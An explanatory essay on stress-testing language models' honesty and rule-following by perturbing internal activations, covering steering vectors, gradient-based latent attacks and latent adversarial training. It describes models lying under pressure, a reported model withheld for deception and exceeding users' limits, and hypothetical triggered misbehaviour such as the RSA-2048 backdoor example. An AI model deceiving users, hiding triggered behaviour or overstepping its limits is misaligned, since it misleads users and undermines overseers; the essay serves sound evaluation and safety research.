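# Stress-testing AI honesty and rule-following by perturbing internal activations

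## Activations, dispositions and the limits of testing with prompts

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Developers and outside evaluators mostly test such models for safety by sending them prompts and grading the replies. Some researchers also alter the numbers a model is computing with while it runs, and record how large an alteration it takes before the model lies or breaks a rule. They do this because prompt testing can find bad behaviour but cannot show that there is no more of it to find.

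### From a prompt to a probability

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The prompt "The pump failed its inspection. Inspection report: the pump" has eleven tokens if each word and punctuation mark counts as one. The model then looks up a starting vector, a long list of numbers, for each token.

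From there the text passes through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the process as a running vector at each token, which every layer updates by addition. Each layer has two steps. The attention step computes a weighted mix of the vectors at the current token and all earlier ones, and adds the result to the current token's vector. The feed-forward step works on one token's vector alone and adds its own result. Leaving aside a rescaling before each step, the whole layer comes to

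new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output.

Each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so the vector at the top of the stack is the starting vector plus every layer's contribution. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes this running vector as a communication channel that all the components share. This also makes the model easy to tamper with, because a researcher can add her own vector at layer 15, just as the layer itself does, and the later layers will process the sum as they would any other.

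From here on, "activation" means the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), which follows Meta's Llama design, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each. A model of that size computes 352 activations, or about 1.4 million numbers, for the eleven-token prompt about the pump.

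The model predicts the next token from the last token's vector at the last layer, the only vector there that can depend on the whole prompt. It multiplies this vector by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the total. Suppose "failed" scores 6, "passed" scores 3 and nothing else comes close. Then "failed" is *e*³, or about 20, times as probable as "passed", which gives them probabilities of roughly 95% and 5%. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next.

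A model can give a true report on most runs of the same prompt and a false one on a few. If something closes the three-point gap between the scores for the two reports, they become equally likely.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Any model that can write a convincing report that a pump failed inspection can very likely write a convincing report that it passed. Being able to write the false report is a capability, but whether the model writes it when its user would obviously like the pump to have passed depends on its disposition. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and propensities as the model's behavioural tendencies. Most of the literature uses "propensity" for what this text calls "disposition". The paper's example is a model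 that has the knowledge to instruct someone in making a bioweapon but refrains.

A model can become more capable while becoming less honest or worse at following rules. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, internal tests had found the model better at completing complex tasks, but worse at staying within users' limits and less reliable when it explained what it had done. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026), drawing on the New York Times, adds that the model showed high levels of what OpenAI regarded as deception. Both accounts are second-hand, but if they are right, OpenAI withheld a more capable model because of problems with its honesty and rule-following.

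Dispositions also have to be measured differently from capabilities, because more of a capability is never worse, but a disposition can be too strong or too weak for a task. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) therefore model the chance of success on a task that depends on a disposition as high within a certain range of that disposition and lower on either side. For example, suppose a system that prefers red has to choose the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, a fairly strong preference does no harm. When they measured such tendencies in six families of models, estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and dispositions and capabilities together predicted it better than either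 did alone.

Rule-following also involves this trade-off. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Journal that the hard part was finding the line between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness". A model that asks permission at every step breaks no rules but is not very useful.

The strength of a disposition can also vary within a single model. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes a procedure in which the tester shifts a model along a scale from −3 to +3 by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the conversation starts. Calling a model honest is therefore a claim about how it behaves across a range of situations, and the value of that claim depends on which situations the range includes.

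The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as printed in *AI Act Documents*, also distinguishes a model's capabilities from its propensities. It lists the ability to deceive as a capability, and the tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, such as to deceive, as a propensity. Another listed propensity is "lawlessness", which covers acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties that a person in the same position would have.

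Honesty roughly means not asserting what one believes to be false. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and is meant to make someone accept it as true. They treat the answer a model gives consistently without pressure to lie as its belief, which lets them distinguish lies from mistakes. Under this definition, a model's honesty doesn't depend on how much it knows. They tested honesty by putting models under pressure to make false statements. Across 27 models, training compute correlated strongly with accuracy (0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). No model they reported on was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are old, but the results give no reason to expect that scaling alone will make models honest.

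Rule-following is the tendency to stay within limits set by a developer, a user or the law, even when breaking them would serve the task. The most heavily tested form is refusal of harmful requests. Another form is staying within one's authority as an agent, where GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly fell short.

### Typical behaviour, worst behaviour

Let *p(x)* be the probability that prompt *x* produces the unwanted behaviour, such as a false inspection report. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A typical-case measurement estimates the average of *p(x)* over the prompts that people actually send. The worst-case measure is the largest *p(x)* over every prompt that anyone could send. This maximum can be very high even when the average is very low, because one prompt in a billion hardly changes the average.

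Whether the average or the maximum matters depends on the use. The average is enough for a tool that summarises meeting notes. The maximum matters when someone is searching for a prompt that makes the model fail, or when one failure would do irreversible damage.

Even the average is hard to estimate when failures are rare. Test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, as Jones and colleagues point out, while deployed models handle billions a day. If one reply in 100,000 is a lie, a test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of finding no lies, but a billion queries will produce about 10,000.

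How much, then, should a clean result reassure anyone? Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out with a likelihood ratio, the factor by which a result should change the odds between two hypotheses. Let the pessimistic hypothesis be a failure rate of *p* and the optimistic one half of that. After *n* independent prompts without a failure, the odds on the pessimistic hypothesis shrink by the factor

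[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ.

With 520 prompts, the size of a widely used set of harmful requests called AdvBench, and *p* at 1 in 1,000, the factor is 0.77. Someone who began at 50% would end at about 44%. At 1 in 100, the same clean record would bring that person down to about 7%, which is strong evidence. At 1 in 100,000, it would barely change their estimate. Larger test sets help only up to a point. By Kaur's calculation, even 100,000 independent prompts cannot halve the odds once the failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Prompt testing therefore works well for common failures, but a clean record gives almost no information about rare ones.

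Extrapolation can partly make up for the limited number of test queries. Jones and colleagues sample many replies to each query to estimate how likely it is to elicit a given behavior, then fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities to project how the maximum will grow with more queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts are useful, but they assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution, which isn't true when an attacker keeps adjusting a prompt until it works.

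The assumption can also fail without an attacker. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a short description of a dilemma has little in common with the input a model gets when it works as an agent, where the relevant fact may be in one email among chat logs, file listings and a fire-safety policy. They concede that their evidence is preliminary.

### Why prompts give only a lower bound

The worst case is a harder problem. An evaluator can try only some of the possible prompts, and an untried one may produce worse behaviour than any in the test. If the worst prompt tested makes the model lie 30% of the time, the true worst case is at least 30% and could be 100%. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out that the behaviours testers find through inputs set only a lower bound on the model's worst input-output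 behaviour.

The only way to turn the lower bound into an exact figure would be to try every possible prompt, and there are too many. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, strings of 20 tokens, which is about the length of one sentence. Testing them all at a billion queries a day would take 10⁹¹ days. Current models accept inputs many thousands of times longer than 20 tokens.

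Nearly all of those strings are gibberish, but an evaluator cannot ignore them. Attack programs that choose tokens by following the model's gradients (the calculated effect of each small change on the output) often produce strings that look like noise to a reader and still get a harmful answer. These programs improve on fixed lists of questions because they find prompts that elicit worse behavior, which raises the lower bound. They still cannot supply an upper bound, since a search may find nothing either because the model is sound or because the search was poor.

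*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also concludes that current tests "are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour".

### Changing the activations instead

An evaluator with access to the model's internals can test it without finding the prompt. She can run the model on an ordinary question that it answers honestly and make a latent perturbation, which is a direct change to the activations while the model computes. In the pump example, she might add a vector to the last token's activation at layer 15 and see whether "passed" becomes more likely than "failed". The vector may be a steering vector, which is a fixed direction that pushes behaviour towards some trait, or it may come from an optimisation that searches for the most damaging change, in which case the perturbation is a latent attack. She then varies the size of the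 perturbation to find the smallest one that makes the model abandon its honest answer. This is the minimum breaking perturbation, and its size is used as a measure of how far the model is from lying on that question.

The reading is not automatically sound. Kaur's arithmetic shows that a test provides evidence only to the extent that safe and unsafe models respond to it differently. One trial of an attack that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts when the harm is a one-in-a-thousand event. If the attack broke 90% of both, it would provide none. Since a large enough change to the activations will presumably break any model, the test's value depends on how differently safe and unsafe models respond to moderate changes.

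Researchers interpret these tests in three ways. Che and colleagues take the view that a model has a safety margin if it holds up under tampering harsher than any prompt. Others see easy breakage as evidence that safety training is shallow. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* that minor shifts in activations cause unsafe responses in models with safety training, and they take this to mean that the harmful behaviour is still in the model. Sceptics object that the tests examine states that don't matter, since *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues that steering almost surely puts a model into states that no prompt can produce.

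These views differ on four questions. Does the size of a perturbation mean anything, given that length in a 4,096-dimensional space has no natural unit? Do models that fail under latent attack also fail under prompts? When a steered model lies, did the steering reveal an existing disposition or create one? Do the experimental results, so many of which concern refusal, carry over to honesty?

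## How an attack on activations is built and scored

A latent perturbation replaces an activation *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + δ

where δ is the vector that the evaluator adds. Tests differ in where δ comes from, where in the model the evaluator puts it, and how she grades the text that comes out. The length of δ, written ‖δ‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Researchers dispute whether a given length means the same thing in two different models, but within one model at one layer it is a reasonable ruler.

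### A steering vector from contrasting examples

The commonest way to get δ is to subtract averages. The evaluator collects pairs of texts that share a prompt and differ in the behaviour she is testing, for example a false inspection report and a true one about the same pump. She runs the model on each text, records the activation at a chosen layer and token, and averages the differences over all *N* pairs:

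*v* = (1/*N*) Σ (*a*ᵢ⁺ − *a*ᵢ⁻)

Here *a*ᵢ⁺ is the activation for the text in pair *i* that shows the behaviour, and *a*ᵢ⁻ is the activation for the one that doesn't. Subtraction cancels what the two texts share, such as the subject and layout, and averaging removes many of the quirks of individual pairs. With luck, the result mostly represents the behaviour. If activations had only two numbers, and the false reports averaged (6, 2) while the true ones averaged (2, 5), *v* would be (4, −3), which has length 5.

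To steer the model, she adds a multiple of this vector to the activation, *h*′ = *h* + α*v*. The multiplier α is the dose. At α = 1 the activation moves by the whole distance between the two averages, and a negative α pushes it away from the behaviour. With the example vector above, a dose of 2 moves the activation 10 units. The size of the perturbation depends on the vector's length as well as the dose, so published doses are hard to compare. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of steering against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the best coefficient for one model was 2,000, while some runs on the other model had degraded at 500.

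Multiple-choice questions make the pairs easy to build. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used 300 of them for each of five behaviours. Both texts in a pair contain the same question, but one ends in "(A)" and the other in "(B)", and the activation comes from the letter.

Free text is harder because no single token stands for the behaviour. They therefore had each model write both replies itself, once under a system prompt telling it to show the behaviour and once under a prompt telling it to do the opposite. They tried averaging the activation over the whole reply, reading it at the reply's last token, and reading it at the prompt's last token. At the prompt's last token the model hasn't started writing, so the activation can only reflect what the model is set up to do.

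Researchers also have to choose the layer and the dose, usually by trying every combination. With 22 layers and five doses, that took Hundia and colleagues 110 runs for each behaviour in each model. To reduce the number of runs, they measured how well the two groups of examples separate along *v* at each layer, dividing the gap between the group averages by the typical spread within a group. On multiple-choice questions, trying only the three layers with the best separation took 15 runs and achieved a median of 97% of the full search's improvement.

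### A random direction

A random direction is simpler still. The evaluator draws one number from a normal distribution for each entry of the activation, giving a vector *z*, and divides by its length:

*u* = *z* / ‖*z*‖

An evaluator can perturb activations in a random direction by adding ε*u*, where *u* is a unit vector drawn so that every direction is equally likely and ε is the size of the perturbation. Evaluators mostly use such vectors for comparison, to see how much of an effect comes from disruption alone.

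In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given direction. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For a random vector in *d* dimensions, its typical size is 1/√*d*, which is 1/64 for activations of 4,096 numbers. Measured cosines are similarly small. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared 320 random directions with a steering vector in the model Qwen3-14B and found that the cosines had a standard deviation of 0.014, or about 1/71. A random push therefore has only a tiny fraction of its length along the steering vector.

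### A perturbation found by gradient steps

The average difference in activations between two sets of examples gives a direction from one set towards the other, but this may not be the most damaging direction. To get closer to the worst case, the evaluator has to search for more damaging directions.

Let *x* be the prompt and *ỹ* the unwanted reply. Define a loss, *L*(δ) = −log *P*(*ỹ* | *x*, δ), which is small when the perturbed model is likely to produce the unwanted reply. The search is then

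minimise *L*(δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ε is the perturbation budget. *COLD-Steer* (2026) poses the same kind of problem over a whole set of examples, as choosing the change that maximises the product of the probabilities of all the target answers. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum of losses.

The standard method for solving this is projected gradient descent. It starts from no perturbation, or a very small one, and repeats two steps. In the first, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to δ and moves a little way downhill:

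δ ← δ − η∇*L*(δ)

where η sets the size of the move. In the second, it checks the length. If δ has grown beyond the budget, it shrinks δ back to the edge without changing its direction:

δ ← εδ / ‖δ‖

The loop ends when the loss stops falling. Without the second step, the search could always lower the loss by making δ longer, so a success would not show how close the model was to misbehaving.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used this loop to generate attacks for a model to train against. They distinguish targeted attacks, which aim at a specific bad reply as above, from untargeted ones, which maximise the loss on the good reply regardless of what replaces it. Honesty tests need the targeted kind, because a model that produces gibberish instead of the true answer hasn't lied.

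Some attacks deliberately set no size budget. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) optimise extra vectors of any size, placed after the prompt's embeddings, to find the worst behaviour the model can produce. Such a test can show that a behaviour is reachable, but not how large a perturbation is needed to reach it.

### The smallest change that breaks the model

A search with a fixed budget gives a yes or a no. To get a number, the evaluator turns the problem round and minimises the size:

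*r*\*(*x*) = min ‖δ‖ subject to *P*(unwanted answer | *x*, δ) ≥ ½

This *r*\* is the minimum breaking perturbation for prompt *x*. The threshold of one half is a convention, and an evaluator who worries about rare lies could set it at 10%. In practice, she can repeat the budgeted search with increasing ε until it succeeds.

The definition comes from image recognition. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, defined a classifier's robustness on an image as the length of the smallest change that alters its label. They also worked out the answer exactly for the simplest case. Let *f* be the lead of the current answer over its rival. If the lead falls at a constant rate as one moves away, the shortest route to a tie follows the gradient, and

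*r*\* = *f*(*x*) / ‖∇*f*(*x*)‖

which is the lead divided by the slope. In a real network the slope changes along the way, so their algorithm takes this step, measures the lead and slope again at the new point, and repeats until the answer flips.

In this example with invented numbers, a model has to say whether a valve passed its test, and the valve failed. The honest answer has log-odds of 4 over the lie, where log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The honest answer is therefore *e*⁴ ≈ 55 times as likely as the lie, which has a 1.8% chance. In the steepest direction, each unit of perturbation lowers the log-odds by 0.5, so the two answers become equally likely after 4 / 0.5 = 8 units. If activations at this layer have an average length of 100, the breaking perturbation is 8% of that length.

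| Perturbation in the steepest direction | Lead of the honest answer | Chance of a lie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 4 | 1.8% |
| 4 units | 2 | 12% |
| 8 units | 0 | 50% |
| 12 units | −2 | 88% |
| 16 units | −4 | 98% |

A typical random direction has 1/64 of the effect per unit, so it needs about 512 units, five times the length of the activation. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves more generally that random noise has to be about √*d* times as large as the worst-case change if the boundary between the two answers is close to flat. That may be a fair approximation over 8 units, but it almost certainly isn't over 512, and a real model would probably be writing nonsense long before it reached even odds.

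Their result also covers searches between the two extremes. If the evaluator can search only within *m* randomly chosen dimensions out of *d*, the smallest successful change she finds is about √(*d*/*m*) times the true minimum. With 41 of the 4,096 dimensions, or 1%, the factor is 10, so the valve example would need a change of about 80 units. A steering vector whose cosine with the steepest direction is 0.25 would need 32 units.

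The same model, on the same question, can score 8, 32, 80 or 512 depending on how the evaluator chose δ. Only the 8 is the size of the minimum breaking perturbation. Any perturbation that works gives only an upper bound on that minimum, so a poor search makes a model look more robust than it is. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that, on image classifiers, a popular attack that takes only one gradient step gave perturbations about five times as long as DeepFool's, and at least ten times as long on the largest image set.

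Searching activations is at least easier than searching prompts, because activations are continuous and the gradient shows which way to go at every step.

### Which layer, which tokens, one prompt or many

The last layer is a bad place to test because its activation is only one matrix multiplication away from the token scores. Adding the "passed" row of that matrix minus the "failed" row will raise the score of "passed" relative to "failed" in practically any model, however honest it is, so the result would reflect the matrix rather than the model's honesty. An attack at an earlier layer leaves later layers to process the altered activation. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes an experiment that steers at layer 40 so that half the network comes after the change.

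Activations also differ in length from layer to layer. In one of the two models in *Look Before You Steer* (2026), they were about 75 units long at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24. The paper scales its pushes by this length, so the same steering coefficient pushed about 2.5 times harder at layer 24, and the text became incoherent. Someone comparing the layers by coefficient alone would have mistaken this for a difference in behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues attacked four layers evenly spaced through the network, each with its own budget, because this usually worked better than attacking one.

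Attacks also differ in which tokens they perturb. In their multiple-choice tests, Hundia and colleagues add the vector at a single token, the opening bracket just before the answer letter. *From Behavior to Mechanism* adds it at every position, and Luo and colleagues add it only at positions after the prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the prompt, because their training pushes the model and the attacker towards different replies. The choice changes what the test measures, since a vector added at every token of the reply directly affects each word as the model writes it, while a perturbation confined to the prompt is no longer applied once the reply begins.

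The total size of a perturbation also depends on how many tokens it covers. A push of 8 units at each of 100 tokens has a combined length of 8 × √100 = 80 units, so two studies that both report "8 units" may differ tenfold in combined length if one perturbs a single token and the other perturbs 100.

Finally, the evaluator can look for a separate perturbation for each prompt or one that works on all of them. Schwinn and colleagues write the second, universal version as a single δ that minimises the average loss over *N* prompts:

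min over δ of (1/*N*) Σ *L*ᵢ(δ)

where *L*ᵢ is the loss on prompt *i*. The per-prompt version gives the smallest breaking perturbation, but it can also succeed for a dull reason. An optimiser with thousands of free numbers may simply have found a way to make the model write "passed", and a model in that state would write "passed" about a sound valve too.

A universal perturbation guards against this if the questions vary. If the lie is "yes" on 50 of 100 questions and "no" on the other 50, a push towards "no" helps on half of them and hurts on the other half. δ can then only do well on all 100 by changing something that depends on the truth of the answer. The yes-or-no questions in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, by Le and Le (2026), are similarly mixed, with "yes" expressing the target trait on some and "no" on others. The evaluator should then test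 the perturbation on prompts that weren't used to find it.

A δ that breaks every prompt must be at least as long as the shortest perturbation that breaks the most robust prompt in the set, so the length of a universal attack will overstate how far the typical prompt is from failure. An average-difference steering vector is universal because the evaluator computes it once and adds it to the activations for every prompt.

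### From replies to a score

The basic result is a dose-response curve, which plots the share of lies, or the average log-odds of the lie, against the size of the perturbation (the dose). The curve should include a dose of zero, which *From Behavior to Mechanism* uses to check for differences between its own copy of the model and the software that produced the original replies. In that paper, the model always picks its most probable next token, so that any difference between two outputs comes from the dose.

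In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) summarise the curve for multiple-choice questions by fitting a straight line to the average log-odds of the target answer at each dose. They call the line's slope the steerability. In the valve example, the slope would be 0.5 per unit in the steepest direction.

However, a straight line often fits the relationship between dose and response poorly. The measurements in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) rule out a response proportional to the dose. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested coefficients from 1 to 20 and found that the target trait strengthens at small doses, peaks at low to moderate ones and then fades, while the coherence of the text drops steadily towards zero. A single measurement at a high dose could therefore show little of the trait in a model that displayed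 plenty of it at a lower dose, so the evaluator needs to measure the full range of doses.

When a model answers in free text, another language model usually judges which replies are lies, and the judge can be badly wrong. Luo and colleagues checked their judge, and it failed calibration with a macro-F1 of 0.56 (1 is perfect agreement). Sheshadri and colleagues read a sample of replies by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks their automatic grader had marked as successful might be false positives. These errors carry over into the attack success rate, and their size may vary with dose, because a judge that is accurate on normal prose may be less accurate on the strange text that heavily perturbed models write.

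Lying is also difficult to score in a way that refusal isn't. Perturbing a model's activations may confuse it into making false statements, and a judge that checks only for falsehood will count these as dishonesty.

One check is to grade each reply for coherence and set aside the incoherent ones. Schwinn and colleagues point out that this matters more for internal attacks than for prompts, because a perturbed vector corresponds to no real word and may make the text incoherent while removing the safeguard.

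Incoherence is also a sign that steering has made the model less accurate. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), only 30–35% of steered replies at the bottom of a five-point coherence scale were correct, compared with 70–90% at the top. But the correlation between coherence and accuracy across individual replies was only about 0.30, so a model can become less accurate while its replies remain fluent.

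The second check therefore tests unrelated abilities directly, by giving the model standard exams while the perturbation is in place and looking for a drop in scores. *FaithSteer-BENCH*, by Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), uses tests of reading, general knowledge and language understanding. It compares average-difference steering with another method, inference-time intervention, in four models. In all four, the average-difference vectors preserved enough ability to pass and inference-time intervention did not. Two vectors can have the same effect on the target behaviour and do very different amounts of damage to other abilities.

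A clean break is the smallest dose at which the lie becomes likely while the text still makes sense and the exam scores hold up. Sometimes the text stops making sense before the lie becomes likely. The accurate result to report is then "no clean break found up to dose *X*", which is a weaker claim than that the model resists lying.

### When a weak vector flatters the model

Average-difference vectors take little compute to make, and many tests rely on them. Research in 2026 has shown that their effectiveness varies widely. This is a serious problem for robustness testing, because an ineffective vector and a robust model produce the same result.

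The effects of steering vary by concept and by model. Hundia and colleagues steered three models towards hallucination on multiple-choice questions. With the best layer and dose, the share of answers matching the target rose from 32% to 96% in Gemma-2-9B, but only from 28% to 66% in Qwen3.5-9B. Ding and colleagues found a similar gap between older models. On their hallucination questions, average-difference steering raised the average probability of the target answer from 0.59 to 0.78 in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 0.46 to 0.52 in Qwen2.5-7B. The smaller increase in Qwen may be due to a worse steering vector, so these two results alone don't show that Qwen is more resistant to steering.

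How the vector is built matters just as much. When Ding and colleagues used the main axis of variation in the Llama activations rather than the average difference, the probability fell from 0.59 to 0.36 instead of rising.

The wording of a question also affects how well steering works. Le and Le started with steering vectors that worked on a set of questions, then searched for small changes to the questions, such as synonyms and misspellings, that kept the meaning but weakened the steering. The share of questions on which the vector still shifted the model in the intended direction fell by up to 64%. Ordinary typos would presumably do less harm, since the search looked specifically for changes that weakened the steering. But a model that seems to resist steering on one phrasing may not resist it on another, so a careful test should use several.

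Ding and colleagues set a stricter test for the same problem. They chose one dose per method on separate data and kept it fixed while they changed the prompts with role-play framings, new templates and Base64, which rewrites text as letters, digits and symbols. Each method had to pass three gates: control the behaviour on ordinary prompts, avoid serious loss of other abilities, and keep control on the changed prompts. Their summary of the refusal results covers two methods in four models. All eight combinations failed the first gate, and only one passed the third.

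This is a poor record, but the gates are strict. To pass the first one, a method must do well on all three of the absolute level of control, the improvement over no steering and the stability across questions. The Base64 result is also less damning than it looks. Encoding the questions lowered the probability of the target answer on refusal from 0.77 to 0.51 in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is about what guessing between two options would give, so perhaps the model couldn't read the questions.

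The choice of layer is also unstable. Le and Le tested an automatic method for picking the best layer, and when they reworded the examples used to build the vector, the chosen layer moved by up to 17 positions. Testers who pick one layer and never recheck that choice could easily be using the wrong one.

Bhattarai and Alhanai offer an explanation for why some vectors fail. They measured how far apart the two groups of examples lie compared with the scatter inside each group:

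SNR = ‖*v*‖² / (total variance of group 1 + total variance of group 2)

Across six models and 38 datasets, this signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability. In artificial activations built with a known true direction for the behaviour, the ratio closely tracked how well the average difference recovered that direction (a rank correlation of 0.91). If real models work the same way, a steering vector is weak when noisy examples have shifted it away from the true direction.

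In the valve example, a vector whose cosine with the steepest direction is only 0.1 would need 80 units to reach even odds. The evaluator would report a model ten times as robust as it is, and her dose-response curve would not reveal the mistake. The explanation is still tentative, because the evidence from real models is correlational and comes only from multiple-choice questions. Hundia and colleagues found that their similar measure still picked good layers in free text, but an individual reply's position along the steering direction did not consistently predict whether steering would work on it, although it had for some multiple-choice datasets.

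Because many steering vectors don't work, a failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. If a vector makes the model lie at a small dose, while its text stays coherent and its abilities intact, then the smallest perturbation that breaks its honesty is at most that large, however many other vectors fail. If the vector fails, the evaluator learns very little until she has also tried other layers, a better-separated set of examples and an optimised perturbation.

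She can also check that her test can find a break at all. Luo and colleagues did this for their audit of steering vectors after their main vector failed it. They reran the audit on an easier task, steering a model from English into French, and the vectors passed in both models they tried. The equivalent for an honesty test would be to run it on a model deliberately trained to lie. If the vector can't break that model either, the vector is at fault.

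## The case for latent attacks as a safety margin

Most people who use a language model can only send it text, so they can't carry out a latent attack. Researchers who defend latent attacks as safety tests see this as an advantage. They argue that a model that stays honest under pressure most users can't apply will probably stay honest under the pressure they can. The argument grew out of a problem with adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a model fail and then train the model on them.

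### Failures that nobody can write down

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues recommend this kind of training for settings where a single bad action can be catastrophic. Paul Christiano had already suggested in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) that algorithms able to learn competently when catastrophes are possible may be an important part of AI alignment.

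But developers can only train on failures they can produce, and Christiano described one they can't. Suppose a model behaves well until its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. Nobody had factored it when he used the example. Checking a proposed pair of factors takes one multiplication, but finding the pair is far beyond any known method. An adversary could therefore know exactly what triggers the misbehavior and still be unable to write the prompt. Yet someone may publish the factors one day, and the deployed model would then misbehave on any input that contained them.

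Hubinger (2019) discusses this example in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* and points out that the same trick works with any condition that is easier to recognise than to produce. The trigger could be text dated after the model's training ended. It could also be a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture in mathematics, in which case the adversary can't even show that a triggering input exists.

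Hubinger also calculates how much a clean training record is worth. Suppose a model has gone through *n* training steps without a failure and will go through *m* steps in deployment. If every failure rate was equally plausible at the start, the chance of at least one failure in deployment is

*m* / (*m* + *n* + 1)

After a million training steps without a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% in the next 10,000 steps but 99.9% in the next billion. Even these figures assume that deployment looks just like training, which is false if a model is waiting for a trigger that appears only in deployment.

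### Describing a failure instead of producing one

In 2019 Christiano proposed relaxed adversarial training, which makes the adversary's job easier by letting it describe an input that would make the model fail rather than write one. The description, which he called a pseudo-input, might be "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". A judge then works out how the model would behave on inputs that fit the description, and training penalises the model if that behaviour is bad.

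Some descriptions must be ruled out because no model could behave acceptably on them. For example, "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" describes a failure by definition. Christiano therefore set two conditions. It must still be reasonably easy for a good model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and it must be easy for the adversary to find a pseudo-input on which the model behaves unacceptably, if one exists.

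"Acceptably" is a deliberately low bar, meant to rule out a narrow class of disastrous behaviour without making the model much harder to build. Honest mistakes and doing nothing useful both count as acceptable. Hubinger lists non-deception among the properties the term might cover. By that standard, a model behaves acceptably if it misreads the pump's inspection record, but not if it reads the record correctly and reports the opposite.

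Hubinger turned the proposal into a formula. Let α be a description, such as "the input contains the factors". Then

P(unacceptable behaviour) ≈ max over α of P(α) × P(unacceptable behaviour | α)

The first term is the chance that a deployment input fits the description, and the second is the chance that the model misbehaves on such an input. Suppose that, once someone has published the factors, one input in ten million contains them and the model lies every time. The product is 1 in 10 million, or 100 lies a day at a billion queries a day. Suppose instead that one input in a thousand comes from a user who badly wants good news, and the model lies on 0.05% of those. That product is five times as large, so this everyday weakness is worse. The product cannot exceed the true failure rate, because it includes only the failures that fit one description.

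With this formula, developers no longer need a strict rule about which descriptions to allow, since a far-fetched one gets a tiny first factor. The second factor is harder to estimate. Nobody can sample inputs that contain the prime factors of RSA-2048, so developers have to examine the model itself. Hubinger concluded that the scheme depends on transparency tools, which are methods for finding out what a model is computing and why. He thought the hardest requirement was that a competitive model exist that is acceptable and can be shown to be acceptable. His scheme also builds both the adversary and the judge out of the model under training, with human help, so a dishonest model might end up assessing itself.

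### The surgeon

Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, proposed a version that needs much less understanding of the model. He called the model under training the agent and its adversary the surgeon. The agent first processes an input as usual. The surgeon, which has access to the agent's activations and output, then searches for a change to the activations that makes the output as bad as possible. Finally, the developer updates the agent to behave well despite the change.

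The RSA-2048 example shows why this helps. That model has to compute whether the factors are present, and some of its activations have to carry the result to the layers that choose between good and bad behaviour. The surgeon can trigger the bad behaviour without the factors if it finds and edits those activations. Jermyn compares the surgeon's edits to intrusive thoughts, which put something bad into the agent's processing even when the prompt is harmless, so that training can teach the agent not to act on it.

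He wanted the surgeon to be a simple program, closer to a fuzzer (software that feeds another program altered data until it crashes) than to a second large network, because a complex surgeon might have goals of its own. A simple surgeon also avoids Hubinger's complication, since the agent no longer helps assess itself.

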